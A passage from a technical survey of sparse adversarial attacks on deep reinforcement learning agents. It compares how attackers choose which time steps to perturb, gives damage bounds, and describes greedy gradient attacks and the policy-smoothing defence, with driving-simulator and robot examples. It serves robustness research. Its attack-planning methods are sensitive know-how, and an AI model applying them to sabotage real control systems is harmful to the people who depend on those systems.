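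The attacker uses Carlini and Wagner's method to force the chosen action. Sun and colleagues assume that this always works, citing a success rate of 100% on individual inputs. The attacker chooses the time and the target action together, but never checks how large a perturbation the action will require. Sun and colleagues report neither a perturbation bound nor the sizes of their perturbations. Their formula for the perturbation also assumes a victim that outputs action probabilities, and they don't explain how they adapted it to the TORCS victim, which outputs a steering angle.

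### Training a network to pick the moment

Designing $D$ requires knowledge of the task. In the antagonist attack, Sun and colleagues replaced both $D$ and the prediction model with a second agent, the antagonist. It receives the current state and outputs a number $p_t$ and a target action $a'_t$. If $p_t > 0.5$ and the antagonist has attacks left, the attacker computes a perturbation aimed at $a'_t$, again with Carlini and Wagner's method. The antagonist's reward is the negative of the victim's, so reinforcement learning trains it to attack where the victim will lose most. (Later learned adversaries also output the perturbation itself.)

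Unlike the preference gap, this attack enforces the step limit $K$ by counting the attack steps in each episode and blocking any after the $K$th. But the antagonist's input doesn't include the count, so the antagonist can't become more selective as its attacks run out.

The antagonist also encounters failed perturbations during training. Its reward depends on what the victim actually does after receiving the perturbed observation, so it can learn to avoid states where the perturbation doesn't work. The critical point attacker cannot detect these states. The difference is small when the perturbation method nearly always succeeds.

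### How few attack steps were enough

Sun and colleagues report very small numbers of attack steps, but what they counted as success differed between tasks.

| Task | Attack | Attack steps | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORCS | Critical point | 1 | Lower return, usually through a collision or loss of control |
| Pong, Breakout | Critical point | 2 | The paddle misses the ball |
| Pong, Breakout | Antagonist | 3 | The victim fails within one "life cycle" |
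| Hopper | Antagonist | 1 | A "significant" fall in return |
| InvertedPendulum | Antagonist | 2 | The same |
| Walker2d | Antagonist | 3 | The same |
| HalfCheetah | Antagonist | 5 | The same |

The two steps in Pong appear to be the number needed to make the agent lose one point. Sun and colleagues chose $N = 2$ because a single forced action didn't stop the paddle from reaching the ball. Their results for the strategically-timed attack, which they ran for comparison, also suggest that the counts don't cover full games. That attack needed at least six attack steps in Pong, or 9.0% of the time steps, and five in Breakout, or 4.5%. If the counts and percentages describe the same runs, those runs lasted about 67 and 111 time steps, far less than a full game. Losing a whole game of Pong without scoring takes 21 misses, or 42 attack steps at two per miss.

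That is still a small number, but the fair comparison is of two attack steps with five or six, not with the 25% of all steps that Lin and colleagues reported.

The TORCS figure is more natural, because one crash can ruin an episode. Sun and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes for a range of thresholds and found the attack most effective when $\Delta$ was about 0.82. They don't state how many of these episodes ended in a crash. They also used the simulator to check the model's predictions of which steering angles would cause a crash, and 81.5% were correct.

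Running the strategically-timed attack in TORCS required training a different victim, an A3C agent with a short list of steering positions. The attack needed about 80 of 400 time steps to do as much harm as the critical point attack did in one. The critical point attack mostly struck near a corner, where the car is unstable. The strategically-timed attack struck on a straight stretch, where the preference gap was wide because the victim was collecting a lot of reward, but where it could easily recover from a wrong turn.

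The last four tasks in the table involve simulated robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, with victims trained by PPO. According to the paper's abstract, the attack needs "fewer than 5 steps" on all four, but the result for HalfCheetah contradicts this. The highest limit tested was five steps. The standard versions of the other three tasks end the episode when the robot or pole falls over, but HalfCheetah continues, which probably explains why it took more attack steps. The paper gives no numerical threshold for a significant fall in return, so the four counts can't be compared closely with one another or with those of other attacks.

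### A threshold with a second check

*ATS-O2A* combines a threshold rule with a test of what the wrong action changes. In it, Li, Li and colleagues (2023) defined an attack-time function from the highest, lowest and mean action probabilities:

$$C(x_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\pi_{\max} - \pi_{\min}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\pi_{\max} - \bar{\pi}\right).$$

The attacker considers an attack when $C$ exceeds a threshold. The second term depends only on $\pi_{\max}$, because the $m$ action probabilities add up to 1 and their mean is always $1/m$, so it doesn't capture differences among all the actions as intended. When the least likely action has a probability near 0, $C$ is the preference gap minus a constant, and the two rules rank time steps identically.

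They set the threshold in a new way and changed what the attacker does next. For each game they picked a threshold that about a fifth of the time steps would pass, ranging from 0.016 in Pong to 0.13 in Breakout. At a step that passes, a network trained much like Sun and colleagues' antagonist supplies the target action. The attacker then tries both the victim's normal action and the target action from the same state. If both lead the victim to choose the same action at the next time step, the attacker cancels the attack.

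This check removes many useless attacks, but it requires an environment that the attacker can copy or rewind. It can also cancel a good attack, because after a wrong move has lost the point, the victim may well take the same next action as it would have after a successful return.

Li and colleagues tested their attack on DQN and A2C victims in five Atari games, with perturbations from FGSM, PGD and Carlini and Wagner's method. With FGSM, the lowest returns under their attack were not clearly lower than those under the older strategically-timed attack. Both attacks reduced the Pong score to −21. In Ms. Pacman, the DQN victim scored 10 under the new attack and 350 under the older one, but in Space Invaders the scores were 310 under the new attack and 145 under the older one.

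The new attack did better on an index introduced in the same paper, which averages the normalised loss of return with the difference between the success rate and the share of time steps attacked. With PGD, it scored 0.951 against the DQN victim in Pong, compared with 0.886 for the strategically-timed attack. Since neither the success rate nor the normalised loss can exceed 1, an index of 0.951 means the attacker perturbed at most about 10% of the time steps. The algorithm counts an attack as successful if it passes the check, so part of the advantage may come from this definition of success.

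### Choosing frames to compute from

A victim's action values can also vary widely or narrowly within a state, and Pan, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used the variance of $Q$ across actions to select frames:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Q(x)) = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(Q(x,a_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} Q(x,a_j)\right)^2 .$$

The attacker uses the selected frames to compute a perturbation, not to choose when to attack. For example, she records the first 60 frames and keeps the 20% with the largest variance. She computes one perturbation from the average gradient on these 12 frames and adds it to every later frame. So $b_t = 1$ for the rest of the episode, and selecting frames only reduces computation.

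A black-box attacker who estimates gradients by slightly changing one pixel at a time needs 14,112 queries for an 84 × 84 image. Attacking 12 frames instead of all 60 therefore reduces the total from about 847,000 queries to about 169,000.

Pan and colleagues tested selecting frames by variance on a DQN victim in TORCS, with an ℓ∞ bound of 0.05. Over the first 500 frames, the victim scored 571 without an attack and 27 when the perturbation was computed from all 60 recorded frames. Using only the 12 frames with the largest variance reduced the score to 30, while using the 12 with the smallest variance reduced it to 303. The selection failed when only ten frames were recorded. Two high-variance frames reduced the score to 401, while all ten reduced it to 9.

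They also claim, more generally, that changing the observation in a state with higher variance lowers the expected return at least as much as doing so in a state with lower variance, which would make variance a timing rule. But the proof, which appears in an earlier version of the paper by Xiao, Pan and colleagues (2019), assumes that a higher variance goes with a larger loss from the changed action, and this isn't always true. For example, one state might have action values 1, 0.9 and −2, and another 1, 0.5 and 0, giving variances of 2.9 and 0.25. If the perturbation makes the victim take its second-best action, the loss is 0.1 in the high-variance state and 0.5 in the other.

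### Costly mistakes and easy mistakes

One sentence in the 2019 proof refers to a claim that attacks work better where the variance is *small*, the opposite of what the proof is meant to show. This may be a slip, but *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that some papers, which it doesn't name, attack only when the variance of $Q$ is low, to be stealthy. It calls this "quite opposite" to attacking when the victim strongly prefers one action.

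The two rules conflict because they measure different things. Let $g(x) = Q(x,a^\star) - Q(x,a')$ be the difference between the victim's preferred action and the one the attacker wants. Besides being the estimated damage of a single successful swap, $g$ is the lead that the perturbation has to overcome. By the linear argument behind FGSM, a perturbation with ℓ∞ bound $\varepsilon$ can reduce $g$ by about $\varepsilon\|\nabla_x g\|_1$, so the swap succeeds roughly when

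$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{g(x)}{\|\nabla_x g(x)\|_1}.$$

If the gradient is the same everywhere, doubling the damage doubles the perturbation needed. In the Pong example, $g$ is 0.01 when the ball is far away and 1.5 when it is at the paddle. With a gradient norm of 100, the necessary bounds are 0.0001 and 0.015. An attacker limited to one grey level (0.004) could force the harmless mistake but not the costly one.

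An attacker who waits for a wide preference gap or low entropy therefore targets moments when a mistake would seriously harm the victim but may be impossible to induce. Waiting for low variance makes mistakes easier to induce, though they may barely harm the victim. The low-variance rule is stealthy in the sense that small perturbations are enough and the new action is one the victim nearly chose anyway, but an attack can also go unnoticed because it has no effect.

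In practice the gradient varies between states, and many victims are so fragile that even mistakes that lose a lot of reward are easy to cause. *Deep-Attack* reports three sets of results for Pong in which at least 98% of the perturbations changed the victim's action. Attacking 56% of the time steps lowered the score to −9.38, while attacking only 4% lowered it further, to −11.44. When almost every perturbation works, the attacker should choose states where a mistake loses a lot of reward, rather than states where the action is easy to change.

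But when a victim has been trained to resist perturbations, a wide gap may mark exactly the steps at which the attack will fail. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained Pong agents that still scored 21 under attack at every step. Which rule does more damage depends on $\varepsilon$ and on the gradient at each step, and none of the threshold rules uses either quantity.

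## What is lost when the step is chosen before the perturbation

An attacker who considered the perturbation bound and the gradient could rank time steps by the harm she can do at each. Comparing this ranking with one based on the preference gap shows what she loses by choosing the steps before the perturbations.

### Damage at a single time step

Suppose the attacker interferes only at time step $t$. The most she can take from the victim within the perturbation bound is

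$$d_t = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \Big[ Q^\pi\big(s_t, a(x_t)\big) - Q^\pi\big(s_t, a(x_t+\delta)\big) \Big],$$

where $a(x)$ is the action the victim takes on observing $x$. Both terms use the true state $s_t$, because the perturbation changes what the victim receives and leaves the game as it was. The damage $d_t$ is never negative, since $\delta = 0$ is always allowed. If the victim samples its actions, the attacker averages $Q^\pi$ over the action probabilities in both terms.

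*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes an early attack that uses this quantity. The attacker computes a gradient direction, samples several step lengths along it, and checks which action the victim would take on each resulting observation. The attacker then keeps the observation whose action has the lowest value in the true state.

Zhang and colleagues later found a flaw in the direction. The value $Q(s,\pi(s))$ depends on $s$ both directly and through the action the victim picks on observing $s$, so its gradient is a sum of two terms. The direct term describes how the value would change if the true state changed, but the attack changes only the observation. Zhang and colleagues dropped this term and followed only the one that runs through the victim's action. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022)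 uses the same corrected gradient, partly because a $Q$ network may be unreliable on perturbed states absent from its training.

This works for victims with continuous actions, such as a steering angle. A DQN victim has discrete actions, so its attacker can instead run targeted PGD towards each alternative action, starting with the worst, and stop at the first success. With six actions, this takes at most five runs.

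### Why the preference gap is only an upper bound

Measured in units of return, the preference gap is $G_t = \max_a Q^\pi(s_t,a) - \min_a Q^\pi(s_t,a)$, and it is always at least as large as the damage:

$$G_t \ge d_t .$$

The gap between the values of the best and worst actions equals the damage only if some perturbation within $\varepsilon$ makes the victim take the worst action instead of the best. Suppose the ball is at the paddle in Pong and the three movements are worth 0.60 (up), 0.40 (stay) and −0.90 (down). If a perturbation within $\varepsilon$ can turn "up" into "stay" but not into "down", the gap is 1.5 and the damage is 0.2. Raising $\varepsilon$ may increase the damage but doesn't change the gap.

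The two differ more in some states than in others. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises existing white-box attacks for ignoring this variation by perturbing every state in the same way, regardless of how vulnerable it is.

The softmax that Lin and colleagues applied to DQN victims further weakens the connection between the attacker's timing score and the return the victim can lose. Take a state with action values 10, 10 and 0, and another with values 3, 0 and 0. The gap between the best and worst actions is 10 in the first state and 3 in the second, but after a softmax with temperature 1 the gaps are 0.50 and 0.86, so the attacker would prefer the second state. The other timing rules look for a high value estimate, which Kos and Song computed on the original image, or a low entropy, which Qu and colleagues computed before searching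 for pixels to change. Neither sets an upper or lower bound on the damage a perturbation can cause.

### An illustration with three states

The following numbers are invented. An episode contains three states worth considering, and the damages simply add up.

| State | Preference gap | Damage within ε | What the attacker can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | No allowed perturbation changes the action |
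| B | 6 | 4 | She can force a bad action, but not the worst |
| C | 3 | 3 | She can force the worst action |

With a step limit of $K = 1$, an attacker using the gap rule perturbs A and does no damage, while an attacker using joint selection perturbs B and does 4 damage. With $K = 2$, the first attacker perturbs A and B for a total of 4, and the second perturbs B and C for a total of 7. With $K = 3$, both do the same damage because they perturb all three states.

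The gap rule would do better in this example if the attacker computed each perturbation before deciding whether to use an attack step. At A, she would see that the victim's action doesn't change and keep the step. She would then go on to B, and later to C, and do as well as joint selection. But this check doesn't always correct the ranking. If the damage at B were 1 instead of 4, the perturbation there would still change the action, so an attacker with $K = 1$ would use her only step at B, although the damage at C would have been 3.

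It is also possible to say how much the gap rule can lose in a case like this. Let $S$ be the $K$ steps with the largest gaps and $S^\ast$ the $K$ steps with the largest damages. The gaps in $S$ add up to at least as much as those in $S^\ast$, which in turn add up to at least as much as the damages in $S^\ast$. Subtracting the damage done in $S$ from both ends gives

$$\sum_{t \in S^\ast} d_t - \sum_{t \in S} d_t \;\le\; \sum_{t \in S} \left(G_t - d_t\right).$$

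So the attacker loses at most the amount by which the damage falls short of the gap at the steps she chose. At A the shortfall is 10, and for $K = 1$ the actual loss is 4. If she can force the worst action at every step she chooses, this bound is zero and the gap rule is as good as joint selection.

### When two stages cost nothing

Lin and colleagues' mixed integer problem looks intractable because the attacker has to search over sets of steps. She doesn't need this search if no attack changes the states that follow. The total damage is then a sum with one term per attacked step, and the term for step $t$ depends only on $\delta_t$, so the best perturbation at $t$ is the same whichever other steps she attacks.

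1. At every time step, compute the perturbation with the largest damage $d_t$.
2. Sort the time steps by $d_t$.
3. Set $b_t = 1$ at the $K$ steps with the largest values.

This two-stage method is exact. For the Pong game of 1,250 time steps with $K = 5$, the attacker would solve 1,250 perturbation problems and sort the results, instead of checking about 25 trillion sets of five steps. Splitting the problem therefore doesn't weaken the attack, as long as she computes the perturbations before choosing the steps.

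A victim that recommends a film to a new, unrelated visitor at each time step would meet the condition. Pong comes fairly close when the attack steps are in different rallies, since the game serves a new ball after every point, but it clearly doesn't when they are in the same rally. The procedure also requires the whole list of damages before the first attack. An attacker in a live game has to compare $d_t$ with a threshold instead, and may use up her steps too early, as with the preference gap.

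What happens when attacks do change later states follows from an identity that researchers use to compare two policies. Let $V^\pi(s)$ be the return the undisturbed victim expects from state $s$. In any episode, the differences between successive values cancel, so that

$$R - V^\pi(s_1) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\left[ r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1}) - V^\pi(s_t) \right],$$

with a value of zero after the last step. Taking expectations over the attacked game turns $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ into $Q^\pi(s_t, \tilde a_t)$, where $\tilde a_t$ is the action the victim takes under attack. The expected return it loses is therefore

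$$V^\pi(s_1) - \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\left( V^\pi(s_t) - Q^\pi(s_t,\tilde a_t)\right)\right].$$

The terms average to zero at steps without an attack, and at an attack step the term is the damage of the chosen perturbation. Single-step damages therefore add up, even though $Q^\pi$ assumes an undisturbed future, as long as the attacker measures each one in the state that the attacked victim actually reaches. For example, a second perturbation aimed at a ball that the paddle has already missed contributes 0, because all actions are then worth the same.

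*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a version of this identity to an attacker who perturbs some members of a team of agents during only the first $K$ time steps. It bounds how much each attacked step can add to the team's safety cost, and the sum of these bounds gives a developer an upper limit on the harm from a short attack. The result doesn't help an attacker choose which steps to attack, because they are always the first $K$.

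An attacker who follows the preference gap can do less damage than she could, for two reasons. First, her timing score ignores the perturbation, so she may spend attack steps where she can achieve little. Second, her attacks change which states follow, so a step that looked valuable in the undisturbed game may be worthless when she reaches it, or the reverse. Computing $d_t$ before choosing the step addresses only the first problem.

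### How much the changed states matter

Denial-of-service attacks let researchers study the changed states by themselves, because the attacker has no perturbation to design and chooses only the timing of short interruptions to a controller's signals. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trains an adversary to schedule such interruptions against a conventional controller in three simulated tasks, and compares it with simpler attackers that start jamming immediately.

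On an inverted pendulum and on CartPole (a pole balanced on a moving cart), the learned schedule gained almost nothing. To crash 95% of episodes, an attacker that jammed continuously from the start needed 30 time steps on each task, while the learned adversary needed 34 and 35. On a simulated quadrotor, the learned adversary needed 31, while 80 steps of continuous jamming crashed fewer than 95% of episodes. The learned adversary waited one time step and then usually split its jamming into two blocks. It crashed every episode, while a greedy attacker that jammed immediately in one block crashed only 58% and used 2.7 times as much jamming.

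How much planning the schedule helps therefore depends heavily on the task. The victim here was a linear controller instead of a trained network, and blocking a signal is a cruder attack than falsifying it. But the quadrotor result shows that failing to plan the schedule can weaken an attack greatly, even when the attacker has no perturbation to choose.

Spreading attack steps over the most important moments can also fail because the victim recovers in between. *Understanding minimal time attacks on reinforcement learning agents* reports such failures in simulated robots and proposes an attack confined to a few consecutive steps, which still degraded the victims' performance drastically. This fits the identity, because a wrong movement that a robot could correct does little damage by itself but may put the robot in a state where the next wrong movement does a great deal. Damages computed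 in the undisturbed game would not include that greater damage.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (2020) found less to gain from planning ahead in a small experiment. The attack used a learned model of the physics to choose perturbations that would push the robot as far as possible from its normal path over three time steps. Against agents trained to resist attacks, it was about as strong as an attack that only maximised the change in the victim's current action. The paper acknowledges that this result is preliminary, and three steps is a short horizon. A planner that tried to lower the robot's return, instead of pushing it off its path, might also have done better.

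Many attacks use the single-step damage anyway. *SAJA* (2025), which attacks teams of agents by perturbing both observations and actions, minimises the estimated $Q$ at each time step. The paper argues that a large immediate loss very probably contributes to a low final score, but acknowledges that an optimal attacker might pass one up to lure the agents into a trap later.

### Learning when to use a fixed perturbation method

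If the attacker keeps her perturbation method and optimises only the timing, the problem becomes much smaller. Let $\phi(x)$ be the observation that the method produces from $x$. At each time step she has two options, to hand over $x$ or to hand over $\phi(x)$. With $k$ attack steps left, the lowest return she can expect from state $s$ is

$$U_k(s) = \min\Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma U_k(s') \mid a(x)\big],\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma U_{k-1}(s') \mid a(\phi(x))\big] \Big\},$$

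where $s'$ is the next state, and only the left-hand option remains once $k = 0$. If holding back leads to an expected return of 8 and attacking now leads to 9 with one attack step fewer, she holds back. The recursion uses the victim's real response to $\phi(x)$ and the states that follow, so it takes account of both causes of loss, but only for the perturbations that $\phi$ provides.

This is a special case of a general result. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) show in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that the attacker's problem is a decision process of the same kind as the victim's, and that she can solve it by planning. Planning is difficult because she has a very large number of actions. *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019) points out that each possible perturbed observation is a separate action. Fixing $\phi$ reduces the number of actions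 to two.

Qiaoben, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically-Timed State-Observation Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an attack of this type for continuous control tasks, the Tentative Frame Attack. They objected that earlier timing rules were heuristics without theoretical principles, and proposed a framework for finding the optimal frames to attack with a given adversary. A fixed adversary supplies the perturbations, and the attacker trains the timing strategy online while the victim acts. The attack therefore lies between separate and joint selection, since the attacker fits the timing to the perturbations without adjusting the perturbations in return.

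The most surprising claim for this attack, that it does more harm than attacking at every time step, can't be true if the every-step attack is the best possible one. An attacker who may perturb every observation can also choose $\delta_t = 0$ at any step, so she can copy any sparse attack, and her best attack does at least as much harm. Fewer attack steps can do more harm only if the perturbations at some steps help the victim.

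Standard methods such as FGSM and PGD can produce perturbations that help the victim, because they assume its preferred action is a good one. *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues, 2021) proves this with a small grid world. One end square gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1. The best and worst routes both move right from the same square. An attack that always pushes the victim off its preferred action makes it less likely to move right there, and so keeps it from the −1 square. An attacker who wants the lowest return has to leave the victim alone at that square.

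A second grid world in the same paper shows that good timing isn't always enough. Suppose the perturbation method can only turn "right" into "down" at the shared square, and the −1 square lies in another direction. The victim then moves right if it isn't perturbed and down if it is, so its return from that square is at least 0 whichever steps the attacker chooses. To lower the return to −1, the attacker needs a perturbation aimed at a different action, which the fixed method doesn't offer.

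The result of the Tentative Frame Attack is therefore best read as a comparison between two ways of using the same imperfect perturbations. Read that way, it is credible, since skipping the steps where an attack helps the victim can only improve the attack. It gives no reason to think that sparse attacks are stronger in general, and other experiments suggest the opposite. In *Robust Gymnasium* (2025), a PPO agent controlled a simulated four-legged robot, and attacking its actions every 50 steps hurt it more than attacking them every 100 steps at the same strength. *Beyond Worst-case Attacks* (2024) treats a trained adversary that attacks only periodically as weaker than the same adversary attacking at every step, and the benchmark *ARB4WM* (2026) treats attacks on every frame as its strongest scenario.

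These results don't contradict Qiaoben and colleagues. An attack that switches on and off on a fixed schedule skips perturbations that hurt the victim as well as ones that help it, and an adversary trained to lower the return has already learned not to help the victim. But the *ARB4WM* assumption is guaranteed to hold only when the perturbations are optimal. If they come from FGSM or PGD on a classification loss, a benchmark that tests only every-frame attacks could overestimate the victim's robustness.

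### Why an attacker may still choose the step first

An attacker who computes the damage $d_t$ before choosing when to attack loses the computational savings of separate selection. In an episode of 1,000 steps, computing $d_t$ at every step with ten-step PGD takes the equivalent of 31,000 forward passes, based on Schott and colleagues' estimate for a backward pass. Selecting steps by the preference gap instead, with a limit of 10 perturbed steps, takes 1,300.

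Computing time hardly matters to a developer testing her own agent in a simulator. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, the gradient method for the same objective converged within 10 milliseconds, so 1,000 time steps would take about ten seconds. Computing time matters more in a live attack. Sun and colleagues give the length of a time step in the MuJoCo robot tasks as 4 milliseconds, so the step would end before such a computation finished, although the two figures come from different experiments.

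*Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) timed attacks on two of these robots. FGSM and several attacks that reuse one perturbation for many observations were fast enough for real time, and others were not. Reuse also weakens the case against computing the damage. An attacker who already has a perturbation can find its effect on a DQN victim with one more forward pass, by checking which action the victim would take and looking up the two $Q$ estimates. She then needs 2,000 passes for 1,000 steps.

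Training can also move computation to before the attack. He and colleagues trained a network to predict, from the state alone, the expected effect of a perturbation on future return, which they call the perturbation advantage. They use this prediction to guide the perturbation at every step, but an attacker who can perturb only a limited number of steps could use a similar score to choose when to attack.

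A better argument for selecting the step separately is that the attacker may not have the action values the damage formula needs, since a victim trained with PPO has no $Q$ network. Zhang and colleagues tried to get around this by searching for a perturbed observation to which the victim's value network gives a low value, but found that this typically doesn't work very well. This is to be expected, because an observation with a low value needn't make the victim choose a bad action.

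A black-box attacker can time her attack reasonably well without querying the victim, because whether "up" or "down" matters at a given moment depends mostly on the game. *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses two models, one to predict the next state after each action and one to estimate that state's value. The attacker converts the estimates into a preference gap and, if the gap passes the threshold, computes a perturbation on a substitute agent. To compute $d_t$, she would also have to predict how this particular victim responds to a particular change of pixels, which depends on weights she doesn't have. A damage estimate from a substitute agent could be wrong at the steps where the perturbation fails to transfer.

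Finally, by the inequality above, ranking steps by the gap loses almost nothing, at least as far as the perturbation is concerned, if the attacker can force the worst action at almost every step with a wide gap. The *Deep-Attack* results on Pong suggest that agents without special training are often this fragile, although a changed action need not be the worst one. Against a victim trained to resist perturbations, or under a very small bound, the shortfall can be as large as the gap, and an attacker limited to two or three steps cannot waste any.

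## Greedy gradient attacks that choose the step by the damage found there

An attacker with few attack steps can reverse the usual order by computing a perturbation first, estimating how much it would reduce the victim's return, and only then deciding whether to use an attack step on it. Her attack is greedy if at each step she picks the option with the largest estimated damage, without planning later attack steps. The perturbation then determines the timing, a connection that Lin and colleagues' two-part heuristic lacked, but she still ignores how an attack now affects what she can do later.

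### The procedure, and an attack that comes close to it

At every time step $t$ the attacker does the following.

1. She computes the gradient $g_t$ of the damage with respect to the observation, that is, how the victim's expected loss of return responds to each pixel.
2. She uses the gradient to craft a perturbation $\delta_t$ within the bound $\varepsilon$, with one step as in FGSM or several as in PGD.
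3. She runs the victim's network on $x_t + \delta_t$ to see which action it would take, and estimates the damage from the action values of the true observation.
4. She sets $b_t = 1$ if this estimate is among the $K$ largest of the episode.

Researchers have published all of these parts separately. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, come closest to the whole procedure, with an attack they built to test a defence. Against a DQN victim, their attacker looks for a perturbation that makes the victim take the action $a'$ with the lowest value $Q(x_t,a')$ on the true observation. She applies it only if

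$$\max_a Q(x_t,a) - Q(x_t,a') > \lambda_Q ,$$

where $\lambda_Q$ is a threshold set beforehand. This looks like the preference gap, but $a'$ is the action that the perturbation actually produces. At state A in the earlier example, she would therefore find no damage and keep her step.

The attack uses a threshold instead of a ranking. It also replaces the step limit with a total budget $B$ for the whole episode, $\sqrt{\sum_t \|\delta_t\|_2^2} \le B$, so the attacker can make some perturbations larger than others.

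For victims with continuous actions, Kumar and colleagues dropped the yes-or-no decision. They used an agent trained by DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), in which one network outputs the action and a second, the critic, estimates its $Q$ value. The attacker minimises

$$Q\big(x_t,\pi(x_t+\delta_t)\big) + \lambda\|\delta_t\|_2^2 ,$$

so a large perturbation pays only where it lowers $Q$ a lot. If the damage grows linearly with the perturbation, the best choice is $\delta_t = g_t/(2\lambda)$, whose size is proportional to the length of the gradient. With $\lambda = 10$, a gradient of length 3 gives a perturbation of size 0.15, and one of length 0.1 gives 0.005. The second is small but not zero, so a penalty of this kind concentrates the attack without making it sparse.

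Kumar and colleagues attacked DQN agents in Pong, Freeway and CartPole and a DDPG agent in Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. Their version of Pong ended after one point, usually about 100 time steps. The attack was effective against undefended agents, and in Pong and CartPole it pushed their average reward below the level that the defence guarantees against any attacker with the same budget.

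That defence adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation. If the noisy agent wins a round with probability $p$ when nobody attacks it, it still wins with probability at least $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma)$ under attack, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For $p = 0.9$ and $B = \sigma$, this bound is 0.61. The guarantee covers attackers who plan ahead as well as greedy ones. An attack adapted to the defended agents did much less harm than the guarantee allows, and Kumar and colleagues couldn't tell whether the guarantee is loose or the attack weak. They compared defended and undefended agents, which doesn't isolate how much the threshold $\lambda_Q$ contributed.

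Their set-up also exposes a weakness in step 3. The attacker may perturb each frame only once, when it first appears, but the perturbation lasts as long as the victim keeps that frame in memory. Their main CartPole agent reads five frames at a time, so one perturbation can affect five decisions, and an estimate based on the next action counts only one of them. *ARB4WM* raises the similar possibility that an agent that carries an internal state from step to step may amplify even occasional perturbations as it updates that state. The benchmark tests for this by perturbing every $n$th frame, regardless of the damage.

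### One gradient for both choices

Let $D_t(\delta)$ be the damage at time step $t$ as a function of the perturbation. Without a perturbation there is no damage, so $D_t(0) = 0$, and for small perturbations

$$D_t(\delta) \approx g_t^\top \delta, \qquad g_t = \nabla_\delta D_t(0).$$

The linear argument behind FGSM now applies to the damage instead of a classification loss. Under an ℓ∞ bound, every pixel should move by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the damage:

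$$\delta_t = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_t), \qquad D_t(\delta_t) \approx \varepsilon \sum_i |g_{t,i}| = \varepsilon\|g_t\|_1 .$$

The signs of the entries of the gradient $g_t$ give the perturbation at step $t$, and the sum of the entries' magnitudes, $\|g_t\|_1$, gives the step's score. If attacks don't change later states, attacking the $K$ steps with the highest scores solves the linearised joint problem exactly.

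Under an ℓ2 bound the best perturbation points along the gradient, $\delta_t = \varepsilon\, g_t/\|g_t\|_2$, and the score is $\varepsilon\|g_t\|_2$. This can change which step the attacker should choose. Take observations with only three pixels and $\varepsilon = 0.1$:

| Gradient | ℓ∞ perturbation | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 perturbation | ℓ2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −2, 1) | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | 0.35 | (0.02, −0.09, 0.04) | 0.23 |
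| (3, 0, 0) | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.30 | (0.1, 0, 0) | 0.30 |

With $K = 1$, an attacker under the ℓ∞ bound picks the first state and an attacker under the ℓ2 bound picks the second. The ℓ∞ bound lets the attacker move every pixel by the full amount, which favours states where many pixels matter. Under the ℓ2 bound, moving one pixel reduces how far the others can move, which favours states where a single pixel matters a lot. The Pong agent has 28,224 inputs, so two states with equal ℓ2 scores can have ℓ∞ scores that differ by a factor of up to 168. The preference gap is the same under both bounds, so it can't rank states correctly for both.

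Many attacks compute this gradient and then discard its length. FGSM keeps only the signs of its entries. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* tests attacks that divide the gradient by its ℓ2 length, so that every perturbation has exactly the chosen size. Discarding the length makes sense for an attacker who perturbs every step, but an attacker who can perturb only a limited number of steps should record it first.

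The score takes little computation. Schott and colleagues estimate that it takes the equivalent of 4,000 forward passes for a 1,000-step episode, including the check in step 3, compared with 31,000 for ten-step PGD and 1,300 for the preference gap. The attacker can also use the score to find promising steps and run PGD only at those steps.

The check matters because the score relies on a linear approximation of a nonlinear network. A score of 4 is wrong in a state where even the worst action would do only 1.5 in damage. A state can also score close to 0 because the damage barely rises at first, even though it would rise steeply before the perturbation reached $\varepsilon$.

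### Why discrete actions need a smooth substitute

A DQN victim takes the action with the highest $Q$ estimate. Because the action switches all at once, the gradient is 0 almost everywhere, as with FGSM, and nearly every time step would score 0.

The usual remedy is the softmax that Huang and colleagues used. With $\pi_\tau$ for the softmax of the victim's $Q$ estimates at temperature $\tau$, the smoothed damage is

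$$D_t(\delta) = \sum_a \big[\pi_\tau(a \mid x_t) - \pi_\tau(a \mid x_t + \delta)\big]\, Q(s_t,a).$$

The attacker holds the values $Q(s_t,a)$ fixed. If the victim samples its actions, as A3C and PPO agents do, and the attacker knows the action values, she can compute the exact expected damage by putting the victim's own probabilities into this formula.

For a DQN victim the temperature is the attacker's choice, and it affects the ranking. Suppose there are two actions whose values differ by $G$, and $p$ is the softmax probability of the better one. The score is then

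$$\varepsilon\|\nabla_x u\|_1 \cdot \frac{G\,p(1-p)}{\tau},$$

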